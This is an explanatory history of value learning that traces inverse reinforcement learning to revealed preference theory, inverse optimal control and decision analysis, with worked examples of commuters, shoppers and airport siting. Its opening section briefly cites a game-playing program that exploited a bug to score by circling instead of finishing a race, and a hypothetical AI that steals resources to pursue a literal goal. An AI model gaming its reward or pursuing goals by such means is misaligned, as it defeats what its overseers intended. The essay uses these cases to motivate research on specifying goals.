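# How control engineering and revealed preference economics converged into value learning

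## The problem of inferring goals from behaviour

Value learning is a proposal from artificial intelligence (AI) research to have machines infer what people want, largely from what they do and choose, and act on that instead of a fixed objective. The proposal took shape in the 2010s, but the inference it relies on is older than AI. Economists have asked since 1938 how to infer a shopper's preferences from her purchases, and in the 1960s control engineers began asking which goals would make a given autopilot the best possible design. AI researchers took up their own version in 1998 and called it inverse reinforcement learning.

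### Why infer a goal instead of writing it down

In most AI systems, a person expresses the goal as a number, and the software searches for behaviour that makes the number large. Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls this the standard model and points out that other fields work the same way, with control theorists minimising a cost and economists maximising utility. Utility and reward are numbers that an agent (anything that perceives and acts) tries to make large, and cost is a number it tries to make small.

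It is hard to choose the quantity a system should maximise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a boat-racing game in which a program never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, explains such failures more generally. The goal of curing cancer, taken literally, permits stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects because neither is ruled out. A system can push anything its goal omits to an extreme if that helps it achieve the goal. Soares argues that adding prohibitions one by one does little, because the system still maximises the same quantity and moves to the nearest route that nobody has forbidden. Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, traces the worry back to the mathematician Norbert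 Wiener, who in 1960 urged people to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

People can train a program to recognise cats in a video, even though nobody can write a rule that picks them out. Soares suggests that people might similarly be able to train a program to recognise what they value. Russell and others turned this idea into formal proposals in which human behaviour is evidence about a goal that the machine is not given at the start.

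De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than their actions can show, so any system that learns from behaviour has to extrapolate from a small sample. People may also still be discovering what they like while the system collects data on them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* of a film recommender whose user is still trying out genres before settling on thrillers.

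### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The same few terms recur in nearly all the later history. Suppose a woman driving to work comes each morning to a fork between a short road and a long one.

A *state* is everything about her situation that affects what happens next, such as being at the fork or halfway along the long road. An *action* is something she can do there, such as turning left. The *reward* is a number for each step, higher when the step is better for her. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full size. These, together with the probability that each action leads from one state to another, make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, regardless of how she got there.

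A *policy*, written π, is a rule that fixes what she does, or with what probability, in each state. The *value function* of a policy is the total discounted reward she can expect from a given state onwards if she follows it:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Here R is the reward and E the average over whatever chance events the journey involves.

Suppose each step lasts ten minutes, so that the short road takes one step and the long road two. Each step of driving has a reward of −1, arriving has a reward of 10, and γ is 0.9 (far too impatient for a real commuter, but it keeps the arithmetic simple). From the fork, the short road is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the long road is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2, so she should take the short road.

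That calculation is the forward problem of working out behaviour from a goal. It always has a solution in a process with finitely many states and actions, since at least one policy is optimal. The inverse problem is to infer the goal from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

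Inferring a goal from behaviour is harder than predicting behaviour from a goal. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell with noticing that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Economists had met the same asymmetry half a century earlier. Koopmans (1949) observed that someone who knows the structure behind the data can deduce the regularities in them, but that nobody can deduce the structure from the regularities alone.

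### A commuter who takes the longer road

Suppose the woman takes the long road every day. Perhaps she likes the view, which adds 2 to each step on the long road. Perhaps she dislikes traffic, which subtracts 3 from the step on the short road. Or perhaps she has the same goal as in the last example but wrongly believes the short road is closed. She would then expect that trying the short road would waste two steps, driving to a barrier and back, before she took the long road anyway. She would therefore value the short road at −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 6.2, or about 3.1.

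| Explanation | Short road, as she sees it | Long road, as she sees it | If a new fence hides the view | If traffic on the short road clears | If she learns the short road is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the view | 8.0 | 10.0 | Switches | Stays | Stays |
| Dislikes traffic | 5.0 | 6.2 | Stays | Switches | Stays |
| Thinks the short road is closed | 3.1 | 6.2 | Stays | Stays | Switches |

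All three explanations fit her past behaviour perfectly, but they imply different future behaviour and call for different help. If she is misinformed, a friend could save her ten minutes a day by correcting her. The correction would be useless if she likes the view, but an assistant that planned her holidays around scenic roads would please her. If she is misinformed, that assistant would make every trip longer without benefiting her.

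There are two separate difficulties. The first arises even if we assume that she knows the roads and picks the best one for her. The view, the traffic, or any suitable mixture of the two could still explain her choice, and another thirty years of identical mornings would not tell us which. This is called non-identifiability, which means that several goals fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data of the same kind. Some of this ambiguity is harmless (doubling every reward changes no choice), and some can be resolved with better data. For example, putting up a fence that blocks the view would test whether the view matters to her. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing optimal behaviour across a wide enough range of environments removes this sort of ambiguity.

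An inferred goal depends on assumptions about how goals produce behaviour. This is called model dependence. Suppose a driver takes the same route every morning. A researcher who assumes that the driver knows the roads will conclude that she likes the views or hates traffic, and observing her on more mornings will not make the researcher less confident. A researcher who allows for false beliefs could explain the same data by supposing that the driver chose the route because she was mistaken about the roads.

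Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, describes a method that covers both difficulties. The analyst lists every model worth considering (here, each model pairs a goal with a set of beliefs), keeps those that would have produced the data, and then applies whatever restrictions they are willing to assume. If all the remaining models agree on the feature of interest, here the goal, then the data and the restrictions together identify it. Suppose the commuter knows the roads. Her habit then identifies a love of the view if we assume she is indifferent to traffic, or a dislike of traffic if we assume she is indifferent to views. Heckman considers this dependence of empirical knowledge on assumptions the key insight of twentieth-century econometrics.

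According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the dependence is total. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into a policy and includes the person's competence, biases and false beliefs. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy. Less trivially, reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the commuter who loves the view and chooses well is indistinguishable from one who hates it and reliably chooses what is worst for her. New roads and fences cannot show which she is, because the predictions in the table hold only if she does the best she can by her own beliefs.

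Armstrong and Mindermann add that a preference for simple explanations does not help either, since a planner that just replays the observed behaviour can be described very briefly. That part of their argument is only semi-formal and relies on the idea of a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely. Still, few people would take the view-hating commuter seriously. People constantly infer one another's motives and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone.

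The practical concern is smaller, more believable errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that even a mild mistake about the agent's discount factor, or about how actions lead to new states, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. The closed road is an example of the second mistake, because the researcher assumes the woman is planning with a different map from the one she actually uses.

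Real commuters do make such mistakes. In February 2014 a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time and forced many passengers onto unfamiliar routes. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied 6,946 people who had made exactly the same morning journey on all ten working days before the strike. On the last working day of their data, a week after normal service had resumed, switching to a different journey was 5.4 percentage points more common among those who had left their usual route during the strike than among those who had kept to it. This figure may be too high, because some of the first group changed route for their own reasons. Comparing people whose usual stations closed with everyone else gives 2.6 points, which is probably too low, because closures along the way also diverted some people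 in the comparison group.

In the 2017 version, Larcom and colleagues report a stronger effect in areas where the Underground map distorts distances more, which suggests that the old habits came partly from bad information. An observer who inferred preferences from those habits would have been wrong about some of London's most regular commuters. But Larcom and colleagues also rely on a model, because they infer that the switchers prefer their new routes by assuming that people who have tried both will choose the better one.

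### Copying behaviour without recovering the goal

For some purposes none of this matters. Suppose a driverless car has to take the woman to work tomorrow, and the roads, the traffic and her information are the same as today. The car can simply take the long road, as she does. The value of a policy depends only on the policy, the environment and the reward, so a car that follows her policy exactly gives her what she gets now under any reward function. Skalse and Abate likewise note that someone who infers a reward only to imitate a person doesn't much need it to match that person's real intentions. They also prove that, under the standard assumptions about how people choose, ambiguity in the reward does no harm as long as the reward is used only in the environment it was inferred from.

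Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that copying a learner can be much easier than inferring the rewards behind the learner's behaviour. They study a "no-regret" learner, a person whose average shortfall against the best policy approaches zero with practice. In the simplest case, with a single state, an observer can simply guess that the best action is whatever the learner did last. The observer's total shortfall then exceeds the learner's by at most 1. But for any method of estimating the rewards, there is some no-regret learner for whom the error grows in proportion to time. Watching such a commuter can therefore show which road she settles on without showing how much delay she would accept to keep using it.

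Imitation copies mistakes, so the misinformed commuter goes on getting 6.2 when she could have 8. It also gives no guidance at a fork she has never seen. Arora and Doshi give this as a main reason for inferring the reward, since slight changes in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward may carry over unchanged. That holds only if the inferred reward is correct, and Skalse and Abate find no guarantee that an inferred reward will transfer to new environments. The ambiguity is therefore a problem in the same situations that make a goal worth inferring.

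### Four older fields

Value learning infers a person's goal in order to act on it in new situations on that person's behalf. Earlier fields that inferred goals from behaviour mostly did so for other purposes, and those purposes affected which of the difficulties they had to face.

Revealed preference theory, which began in economics in 1938, studies what choices from known budgets or menus can show about preferences. Its founders wanted to explain consumer demand using what people buy, without relying on claims about their mental states. Decision analysts, who had clients to advise, asked them about their beliefs as well as their utilities. An analyst talking to the commuter would probably have quickly learned about the closed road.

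Inverse optimal control need not involve a person. The engineer starts with a control law, the exact rule by which a machine responds to its state, and looks for the cost functions that would make that law optimal. False beliefs cannot distort the inference because the law and the machine's equations are both given, though several cost functions may still fit.

Structural estimation comes closest to what value learning requires. Economists in this tradition estimate the preferences and constraints behind behaviour so they can predict how people will respond to an untried policy, such as a toll on the long road. They had more reason to do this after the Lucas critique, the argument that relationships fitted under an old policy may not hold under a new one. In 1999, Heckman judged the record of this work mixed at best, because economic data had yielded few stable preference estimates.

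## Revealed preference theory, 1938 to 1982

In the early 1930s economists explained a purchase by saying that the buyer was maximising utility, an inner satisfaction that nobody could define well or measure. The American economist Paul Samuelson described the problem in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970). Asked what utility was, economists of the Austrian school answered in effect that people would not have behaved as they did unless doing so maximised their satisfaction. Nothing a shopper did could contradict that theory, and Samuelson thought it came close to saying only that "people do what they do".

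### A theory of demand without introspection

In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Samuelson proposed to build the theory of demand on a condition stated only in terms of prices and purchases. Economists had already given up several assumptions about utility, including the assumption that anyone can measure it. The most modern of them worked instead with indifference curves, lines on a graph that join bundles of goods a consumer likes equally. Samuelson argued that even this analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", because people who cannot observe the amount of their utility by introspection can hardly observe the slope of an indifference curve that way.

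Historians disagree about how far Samuelson meant to move economics away from utility. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that Samuelson advocated ordinal utility, which only ranks options from worse to better, from about the middle of 1938, and that he never set out to free economics from the concept of utility. Wong, in *The Foundation of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that Samuelson's papers are inconsistent with one another. Samuelson's 1970 account supports Moscati's reading, since he recalled wanting to know which refutable claims about prices and quantities follow if a consumer maximises ordinal utility. But he was looking back over three decades, and the 1938 text reads as if he hoped to do without utility altogether. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, treats revealed preference as a broad programme containing several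 different theories, which makes the disagreement less surprising.

Whatever Samuelson first intended, by 1950 revealed preference theory had come to treat purchases as evidence about preferences. In 1948 he showed how an observer could use a shopper's purchases of two goods to trace her indifference curves. Two years later, according to *Probabilising the consumer*, he showed that if a consumer's choices are consistent enough, a theorist might as well use a utility function to represent the preferences they reveal. Anyone trying to recover preferences from purchases has to consider whether several sets of preferences would produce the same demand, which does not matter if the goal is only to describe demand.

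### The weak, strong and generalised axioms

Samuelson got the idea of a test while arguing with one of his teachers, Gottfried Haberler. Haberler objected to the assumption that indifference curves are convex, which means roughly that people like mixtures at least as well as extremes. Samuelson replied that without this assumption, the price-index calculations in Haberler's doctoral thesis were no good. Those calculations compare what two baskets of goods cost at two sets of prices, and Samuelson realised that the same comparison could refute the claim that a shopper maximises anything.

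Suppose that on Monday bread costs £1 a kilo and cheese costs £2 a kilo, and a shopper buys 1 kilo of bread and 4 kilos of cheese. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 kilos of bread and 1 kilo of cheese.

| Prices (bread, cheese) | Cost of 1 bread, 4 cheese | Cost of 4 bread, 1 cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Monday (1, 2) | £9 | £6 |
| Tuesday (2, 1) | £6 | £9 |

On Monday a shopper spends £9 on a basket of food, although Tuesday's basket would have cost £6 and left her £3 for more food. If she likes more food better than less, she must strictly prefer Monday's basket. On Tuesday she again spends £9, although Monday's basket would now have cost £6, so she must strictly prefer Tuesday's. No utility function that rises with quantity fits both purchases.

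If the baskets are swapped, she buys mostly what is cheap each day. She spends £6 on both Monday and Tuesday, and on each day the other day's basket would have cost £9. She may have passed it over because she could not afford it. The purchases don't conflict, but an observer can't tell from them which basket she prefers.

Samuelson's *weak axiom* rules out the contradiction in the original example. If a shopper buys one bundle when she could have afforded a different one, she never buys the other bundle when she could afford the first. If she buys bundle x¹ at prices p¹ and a different bundle x² at prices p², the axiom requires that p²·x² < p²·x¹ whenever p¹·x¹ ≥ p¹·x², where p·x is the cost of bundle x at prices p.

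Comparing purchases in pairs is enough when there are only two goods. With three it can miss a contradiction. Take a shopper who buys a single kilo of fruit on each of three days:

| Day | Apples | Pears | Plums | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £2 | £1 | £3 | Apples |
| Tuesday | £3 | £2 | £1 | Pears |
| Wednesday | £1 | £3 | £2 | Plums |

The shopper's purchases imply that she prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, yet no two days' purchases contradict each other. For example, she chose apples when pears were cheaper, but she could not afford apples when she chose pears.

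Samuelson conjectured that forbidding longer cycles like this one would guarantee that a utility function could explain the demand. He couldn't prove it, even with help from leading mathematicians, and left it out of the published theory. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950. His *strong axiom* rules out any chain of such comparisons, however long, that leads back to where it started.

The strong axiom is slightly too strict because it does not allow ties. A shopper who likes two equally expensive baskets equally well, and who buys one today and the other tomorrow at unchanged prices, violates it without doing anything odd. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey results based on the *generalised axiom*, which allows ties. It forbids a cycle only if the shopper at some point turned down a basket that was strictly cheaper than the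 one she bought. They also report that a shopper who maximises utility can violate this axiom if every good comes only in whole units, but not if she can also buy at least one divisible good.

### Afriat's theorem

Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that an observer knows a consumer's whole demand function, that is, what she would buy at every combination of prices and income. Real records contain a finite number of purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat took up that case in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964), a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1967. Say that a utility function fits the data if each purchase has at least as much utility as anything else the shopper could have afforded at the time. For any finite list of purchases xᵗ at prices pᵗ, the following conditions are equivalent:

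- The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.
- There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ, one of each for every purchase, such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the data.

The number uᵗ stands for the utility of the basket bought at time t, and λᵗ for the utility of an extra pound at that time. Under the inequality, a basket that would have cost £3 more at time t can be better than the one bought by at most three pounds' worth of utility, and a basket that would have cost £3 less must be worse by at least that much.

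In the contradictory bread-and-cheese example, Monday's purchase requires u(Tuesday) ≤ u(Monday) − 3λ(Monday), and Tuesday's requires u(Monday) ≤ u(Tuesday) − 3λ(Tuesday). Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3λ(Monday) − 3λ(Tuesday), which is impossible because both λs are positive. For longer lists, a computer can do the check by linear programming, because prices and purchases are known and the inequalities are therefore linear in the unknown u and λ.

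When a solution exists, it leads straight to a utility function:

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ).

This function gives each purchased basket xᵗ a utility of exactly uᵗ, because the inequalities prevent any other term from being smaller. Any other basket the shopper could have afforded at time t cost no more than xᵗ, so its term for t, and therefore its utility, is at most uᵗ. Her choices therefore maximised U within her budget. According to Dziewulski and colleagues, the difficult part of the proof is showing that the generalised axiom guarantees a solution to the inequalities.

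The theorem also shows that no finite record of purchases at fixed prices could have settled whether Haberler's objection was right. If any increasing utility function fits the purchases, so does the constructed function, which is concave and therefore has indifference curves of the shape Haberler disputed. An infinite record might settle the question, because some infinite datasets satisfy the axiom but fit only utility functions that are not concave.

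Real shoppers make mistakes, and a single mistake can make them fail an exact test. In 1973 Afriat suggested measuring how serious a violation is. Analysts count a purchase as evidence of preference only if the rejected basket cost less than some fraction of what the shopper spent, and then find the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. In the bread-and-cheese example that fraction is 6/9, as though the shopper had wasted up to a third of her money. Psychologists and economists also built models that treat such mistakes as random variation in choice, and AI researchers later adopted these models.

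### What consistent purchases leave open

Suppose the shopper passes. How much does an observer then know about her utility? The swapped purchases, 4 kilos of bread and 1 of cheese on Monday and the reverse on Tuesday, are small enough to work through. Afriat's inequalities now say only that neither basket is better than the other by more than three pounds' worth of utility, so many solutions exist. Setting both λs to 1 and trying a few values of u gives the following, where b is kilos of bread and c is kilos of cheese:

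| Utility function that fits both days | Which basket she prefers | What she buys with £5 if both goods cost £1 |
|---|---|---|
| min(b + 2c − 6, 2b + c − 6) | Neither | 2.5 bread, 2.5 cheese |
| min(b + 2c − 5, 2b + c − 6) | Monday's | 3 bread, 2 cheese |
| min(b + 2c − 6, 2b + c − 5) | Tuesday's | 2 bread, 3 cheese |

Each function fits the record perfectly but predicts a different purchase at new prices. The record therefore cannot identify which function is correct, the same problem as in the earlier example of the commuter's view and traffic.

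Some of the ambiguity would remain no matter how many purchases were observed. Cubing every utility number does not change the ranking of baskets, and choices from budgets depend only on that ranking. This hardly matters for a shopper choosing one basket at a time, but it would matter to a planner who has to add up rewards over a journey, since a ranking does not determine whether one good step makes up for two bad ones. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant utility function trivially fits every possible record of purchases, just as Ng and Russell's reward of zero fits every policy. Economists exclude it by assuming that people always want a little more of something.

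Hal Varian, in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982), accepted that many utility functions can fit a finite set of purchases and asked what all of them imply. Suppose the shopper has £5 when both goods cost £1 a kilo, and she buys 4.5 kilos of bread and half a kilo of cheese. She could have bought Monday's basket for the same £5, so the new basket must be at least as good. But on Monday she spent £6 on that basket when the new one would have cost £5.50, so Monday's basket must be strictly better. These conclusions contradict each other, which rules out the purchase. The same reasoning rules out any purchase with more than 4 kilos of bread or less than 1, while any amount in between is consistent with her earlier choices. Varian's method gives such bounds for any unobserved budget without assuming a particular formula for utility.

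Here the bounds are wide, covering three fifths of what she could buy with her £5. They narrow if the analyst has purchases from more budgets or makes more assumptions. *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses* (2008) took the second approach. It combined revealed preference with statistical estimates of how purchases change as income rises, so that an analyst could estimate what people would have bought at old prices with a different amount of money.

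A shopper can also pass the test without having consistent preferences. Suppose she has £9 on each day of the original example and picks at random among the baskets that use up her money. She contradicts herself only if she buys less than 3 kilos of bread on Monday, when it is cheap, and more than 3 kilos on Tuesday, when it is expensive. Each has a one in three chance, so she passes eight times out of nine. If she has £9 on Monday and £30 on Tuesday, she cannot fail, because on Monday she could not have afforded any basket that uses up Tuesday's money. The test has statistical power only when budgets cross, so that each contains something the other does not. Varian found no violations in annual data on postwar American consumption, but incomes had risen almost every year and few of the budgets crossed. The same caution applies to recent uses of these tests on language models.

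Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, considered an observer who knows the entire demand function rather than the choices from two shopping trips. The paper gave conditions under which this knowledge determines a single set of preferences. The preferences must be continuous, favour more over less and favour mixtures over extremes. They must also satisfy a Lipschitz condition, a technical limit on how abruptly they vary between neighbouring bundles. This is an identification result in the strict sense, although it identifies only a ranking. It also requires choices from every possible budget, which no record contains.

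The variety of budgets matters as much as their number. Polemarchakis and Selden (1981) studied people buying assets with uncertain returns. Even an observer who knew a buyer's complete demand function, the probabilities and the return on every asset would generally be unable to tell very different preferences apart. An observer who sees only a market's total demand has a further problem, because there may be several ways to split it among the buyers, each with different utilities.

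### When choice is poor evidence of preference

All these results assume that the shopper buys what she likes best among the things she can afford. Amartya Sen attacked that assumption in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), using the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two prisoners must each decide, alone, whether to confess. If both keep silent they serve 2 years each, and if both confess they serve 10 each. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves 20. Confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever his partner does. Now suppose both keep silent because they follow a moral rule against betraying a partner. Each may still want only a short sentence for himself, but someone who infers preferences from choices has to conclude that he wants something else.

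Sen later called this sort of motive "commitment." In *Rational Fools*, his 1976 Oxford lecture, he defined it as choosing an act that one expects to be worse for oneself than an available alternative.

Habit is at least as awkward for revealed preference theory, because habitual choices can look perfectly consistent. A shopper who has never thought about what she likes might always spend half her money on bread and half on cheese. At any prices and income, she buys exactly what someone maximising b × c would buy, where b and c are the quantities of bread and cheese, so she passes every revealed preference test. Given her full demand function, Mas-Colell's theorem would even yield a unique set of preferences, though they would reflect only her rule of thumb. False beliefs cause a similar problem, since a commuter who wrongly thinks the short road is closed will take the long one and appear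 to prefer it.

Defenders of revealed preference can answer by describing the options more fully. They can say that the silent prisoner chose two years with a clear conscience over freedom without one. This kind of answer is sometimes clearly right. Sen later discussed a guest who takes an apple when the bowl holds two but politely leaves the same apple when it is the last one. If the options are described simply as an apple or nothing, she violates the weak axiom, since she picks the apple over nothing and then nothing over the apple. A sensible analyst would count "the last apple" as a separate option, but only because he knows about manners, which he did not learn from her choices. If he may redescribe the options freely after seeing what people do, no choice can refute the theory, just as no choice could refute the Austrians' theory.

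Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists need some claims about mental states to say which options an agent is choosing between, but argues that preferences can still be patterns in choice once those options are fixed. That seems reasonable for forecasting sales. It is much less help to someone who wants to act for the commuter, because the analysis then needs her belief about the closed road as an input, and watching her drive another morning will not reveal it. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, rejects the recent philosophical defences altogether.

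Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, offers a different answer to the charge that revealed preferences cannot explain choices. On her account, explaining means unifying many facts, which doesn't require describing anyone's motives. Samuelson had made a similar point in 1970. A firm that buys ninety-nine inputs has ninety-nine demand functions, and an economist who assumes that it maximises profit can derive them all from a single function. He compared this with physics, where one can describe a falling apple as minimising a certain integral. The comparison supports using utility to summarise behaviour. It does not support the further claim that people want to maximise that utility or would benefit from help in doing so, because neither is true of the apple and its integral.

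Economists have usually treated revealed preference as more than a summary of choices. In *The New Science of Pleasure*, McFadden (2013) describes the traditional view that market choices provide all the measurements needed to reveal people's preferences and assess their well-being. He calls the theory empirically successful but notes that evidence from psychology and other fields now challenges it. Success in predicting purchases does little to support the claim about well-being, because the theory would predict the shopper who splits her money by habit just as well as one who loves bread and cheese equally. Sen complained that revealed preference had discouraged economists from learning about people by talking to them. An analyst could learn about the shopper's habit by asking her, but he would have to trust the kind of introspective report that Samuelson had tried to do without.

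## Decision analysis and the questioning of preferences, 1944 to 2002

Decision analysts had a practical reason to trust what people say about themselves. Their clients faced rare choices, such as where to put an airport or whether to have a medical test, so there was no long record of similar choices to learn from. An analyst could instead ask a client what she would do in hypothetical choices. This makes more sense if a preference is a judgement that explains a choice than if it is only a pattern in behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that most philosophers and decision theorists see preferences as judgements of this kind.

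### Measuring utility with lotteries

The questions came from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They considered a person who ranks lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. If her ranking meets a few conditions, she acts as if she were maximising the average, or expected, utility of the outcomes. The most disputed condition is independence. If she prefers A to B, she must also prefer a lottery with a half chance of A to one with a half chance of B when the other half of each lottery is the same.

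Suppose an analyst wants the commuter's utility for journeys of 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes. He gives the shortest a utility of 1 and the longest a utility of 0. He then asks whether she would rather have a road that always takes 20 minutes, or one that takes 10 minutes with probability p and 40 minutes otherwise, and he varies p until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at p = 0.8, then

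U(20) = 0.8 × U(10) + 0.2 × U(40) = 0.8.

Suppose the same question about 30 minutes gives 0.5. The analyst can then predict choices he never asked about. A road that takes 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability is worth 0.75 to her, so she should prefer the road that always takes 20, even though both roads average 20 minutes.

These answers settle more than a ranking. Cubing a shopper's utilities changes none of her choices from budgets, but cubing the commuter's would lower U(20) to 0.512 and imply that she would gladly take the gamble at p = 0.7, which she would refuse. To see how much freedom is left, let V be any other utility function whose averages rank lotteries as she does. Her indifference requires V(20) = 0.8 V(10) + 0.2 V(40), and the same reasoning applies to every outcome x, so

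V(x) = V(40) + [V(10) − V(40)] × U(x).

V is therefore U multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, much as Fahrenheit is a rescaled and shifted Celsius. Only the scale and the origin are free to choose, and the analyst fixes both when she normalises the utilities to 1 and 0.

### Six attributes of an airport

Airport plans differ in many ways. Six attributes with five levels each give 15,625 possible outcomes, and no client will answer that many questions about lotteries. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa describe a way to avoid asking them all in their book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Their main case study, *Airport Development for Mexico City*, covers the 1971 choice by Mexico's Ministry of Public Works between enlarging the old airport at Texcoco, next to the city, and moving some or all flights to a new site at Zumpango, further out.

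The method depends on two kinds of independence, which the analyst checks by questioning the client. Under *preferential independence*, the client's trade-offs between any two attributes, such as how much money she would spend to save ten minutes of travel, do not depend on the levels of the others. Under *utility independence*, her preferences among lotteries over one attribute do not depend on the levels of the others. If both hold, the analyst can measure a separate utility uᵢ for each attribute, from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and combine them using one weight wᵢ per attribute.

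| Attribute | Worst level | Best level | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, in millions of pesos | 4,000 | 500 | 0.48 |
| Capacity, in take-offs and landings per hour | 50 | 130 | 0.60 |
| Travel time to the airport, in minutes | 90 | 12 | 0.10 |
| People killed or badly hurt per accident | 1,000 | 1 | 0.35 |
| People displaced | 250,000 | 2,500 | 0.18 |
| People exposed to heavy noise | 1,500,000 | 2,000 | 0.18 |

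Each weight is the answer to another lottery question. The 0.60 for capacity means that the officials were indifferent between an airport with the best capacity and the worst of everything else, and a lottery with a 60% chance of the best of everything and a 40% chance of the worst. Each weight applies only to the range in the table, and a narrower range of costs would have given cost a smaller weight. The figures for cost and accidents therefore do not show that the officials cared more about money than about lives.

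In the simplest case, total utility is the weighted sum w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, with weights that add up to 1. The weights here add up to 1.89, so Keeney and Raiffa used the multiplicative form,

1 + kU = (1 + kw₁u₁)(1 + kw₂u₂) … (1 + kw₆u₆),

where k is whatever number makes U equal 1 when everything is at its best, here −0.877. An airport with the best cost and capacity and the worst of everything else then has a utility of 0.48 + 0.60 − 0.877 × 0.48 × 0.60, or 0.83. A negative k means that the attributes partly make up for one another. The officials would rather be sure of getting either low cost or high capacity, with a coin deciding which, than toss a coin for both or neither.

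Someone with an additive utility would be indifferent between those two coin tosses. This strong condition is implicit in the Markov decision process, because a sum of discounted rewards is an additive utility in which the attributes are the steps and the weights are powers of γ. A commuter who can tolerate one bad morning but not two in a row violates the condition.

The study eventually favoured developing Zumpango gradually over moving everything there at once. Mexico City officials supplied the weights, and the people who would live with the noise might have given different ones. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) surveyed other uses of the method, including the siting of power stations.

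### Beliefs and values in the same bet

Nobody knew the probabilities that mattered in Mexico City, such as the chance that demand for flights would outgrow the old site. The statistician Leonard Savage had addressed this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his framework, a person chooses among acts, each with a consequence in every possible state of the world. Savage proved that if her choices satisfy seven postulates, she acts as though she had a single set of probabilities for the states and a utility for the consequences, with the utility unique up to scale and origin. An analyst could apparently recover both her beliefs and her values by offering her bets.

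The uniqueness depends on assuming that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Robert Aumann's letter to Savage of 8 January 1971 gave a case where it isn't. A man's wife needs an operation, and he believes she has an even chance of surviving it. Given a choice between winning $100 if she survives and winning $100 if a coin lands heads, he prefers to bet on her survival, because money will mean little to him if she dies. By Savage's definition, he thinks survival is more likely than heads.

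To put numbers on it, suppose that any sum of money is worth a quarter as much to him if she dies. Compare him with a husband who values money equally either way but puts her chances at 80%:

| Prize of $100 if … | Even chance, money worth a quarter if she dies | 80% chance, money worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| She survives | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| She dies | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
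| The coin lands heads | 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

Every figure in the last column is 1.6 times the one beside it, so the two men rank these bets the same way, and would do so for any others. In general, choices among acts depend only on the product of a state's probability and the utility of what happens there. An analyst can raise the probability of a state, lower the utilities in it to match, and predict the same choices. Both husbands satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so testing the postulates would not expose the problem. But the men need different help, because a doctor who convinced them both that the odds were even would change only the optimist's bets.

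Savage agreed that the difficulty was real. He suggested describing consequences more fully, so that winning $100 as a widower differs from winning $100 with one's wife alive. But his theory then requires people to rank acts in which a man is a widower even though his wife has survived. Savage thought such language was worth adopting, even if it meant saying that he would not mind being hanged as long as it did not harm his health or reputation.

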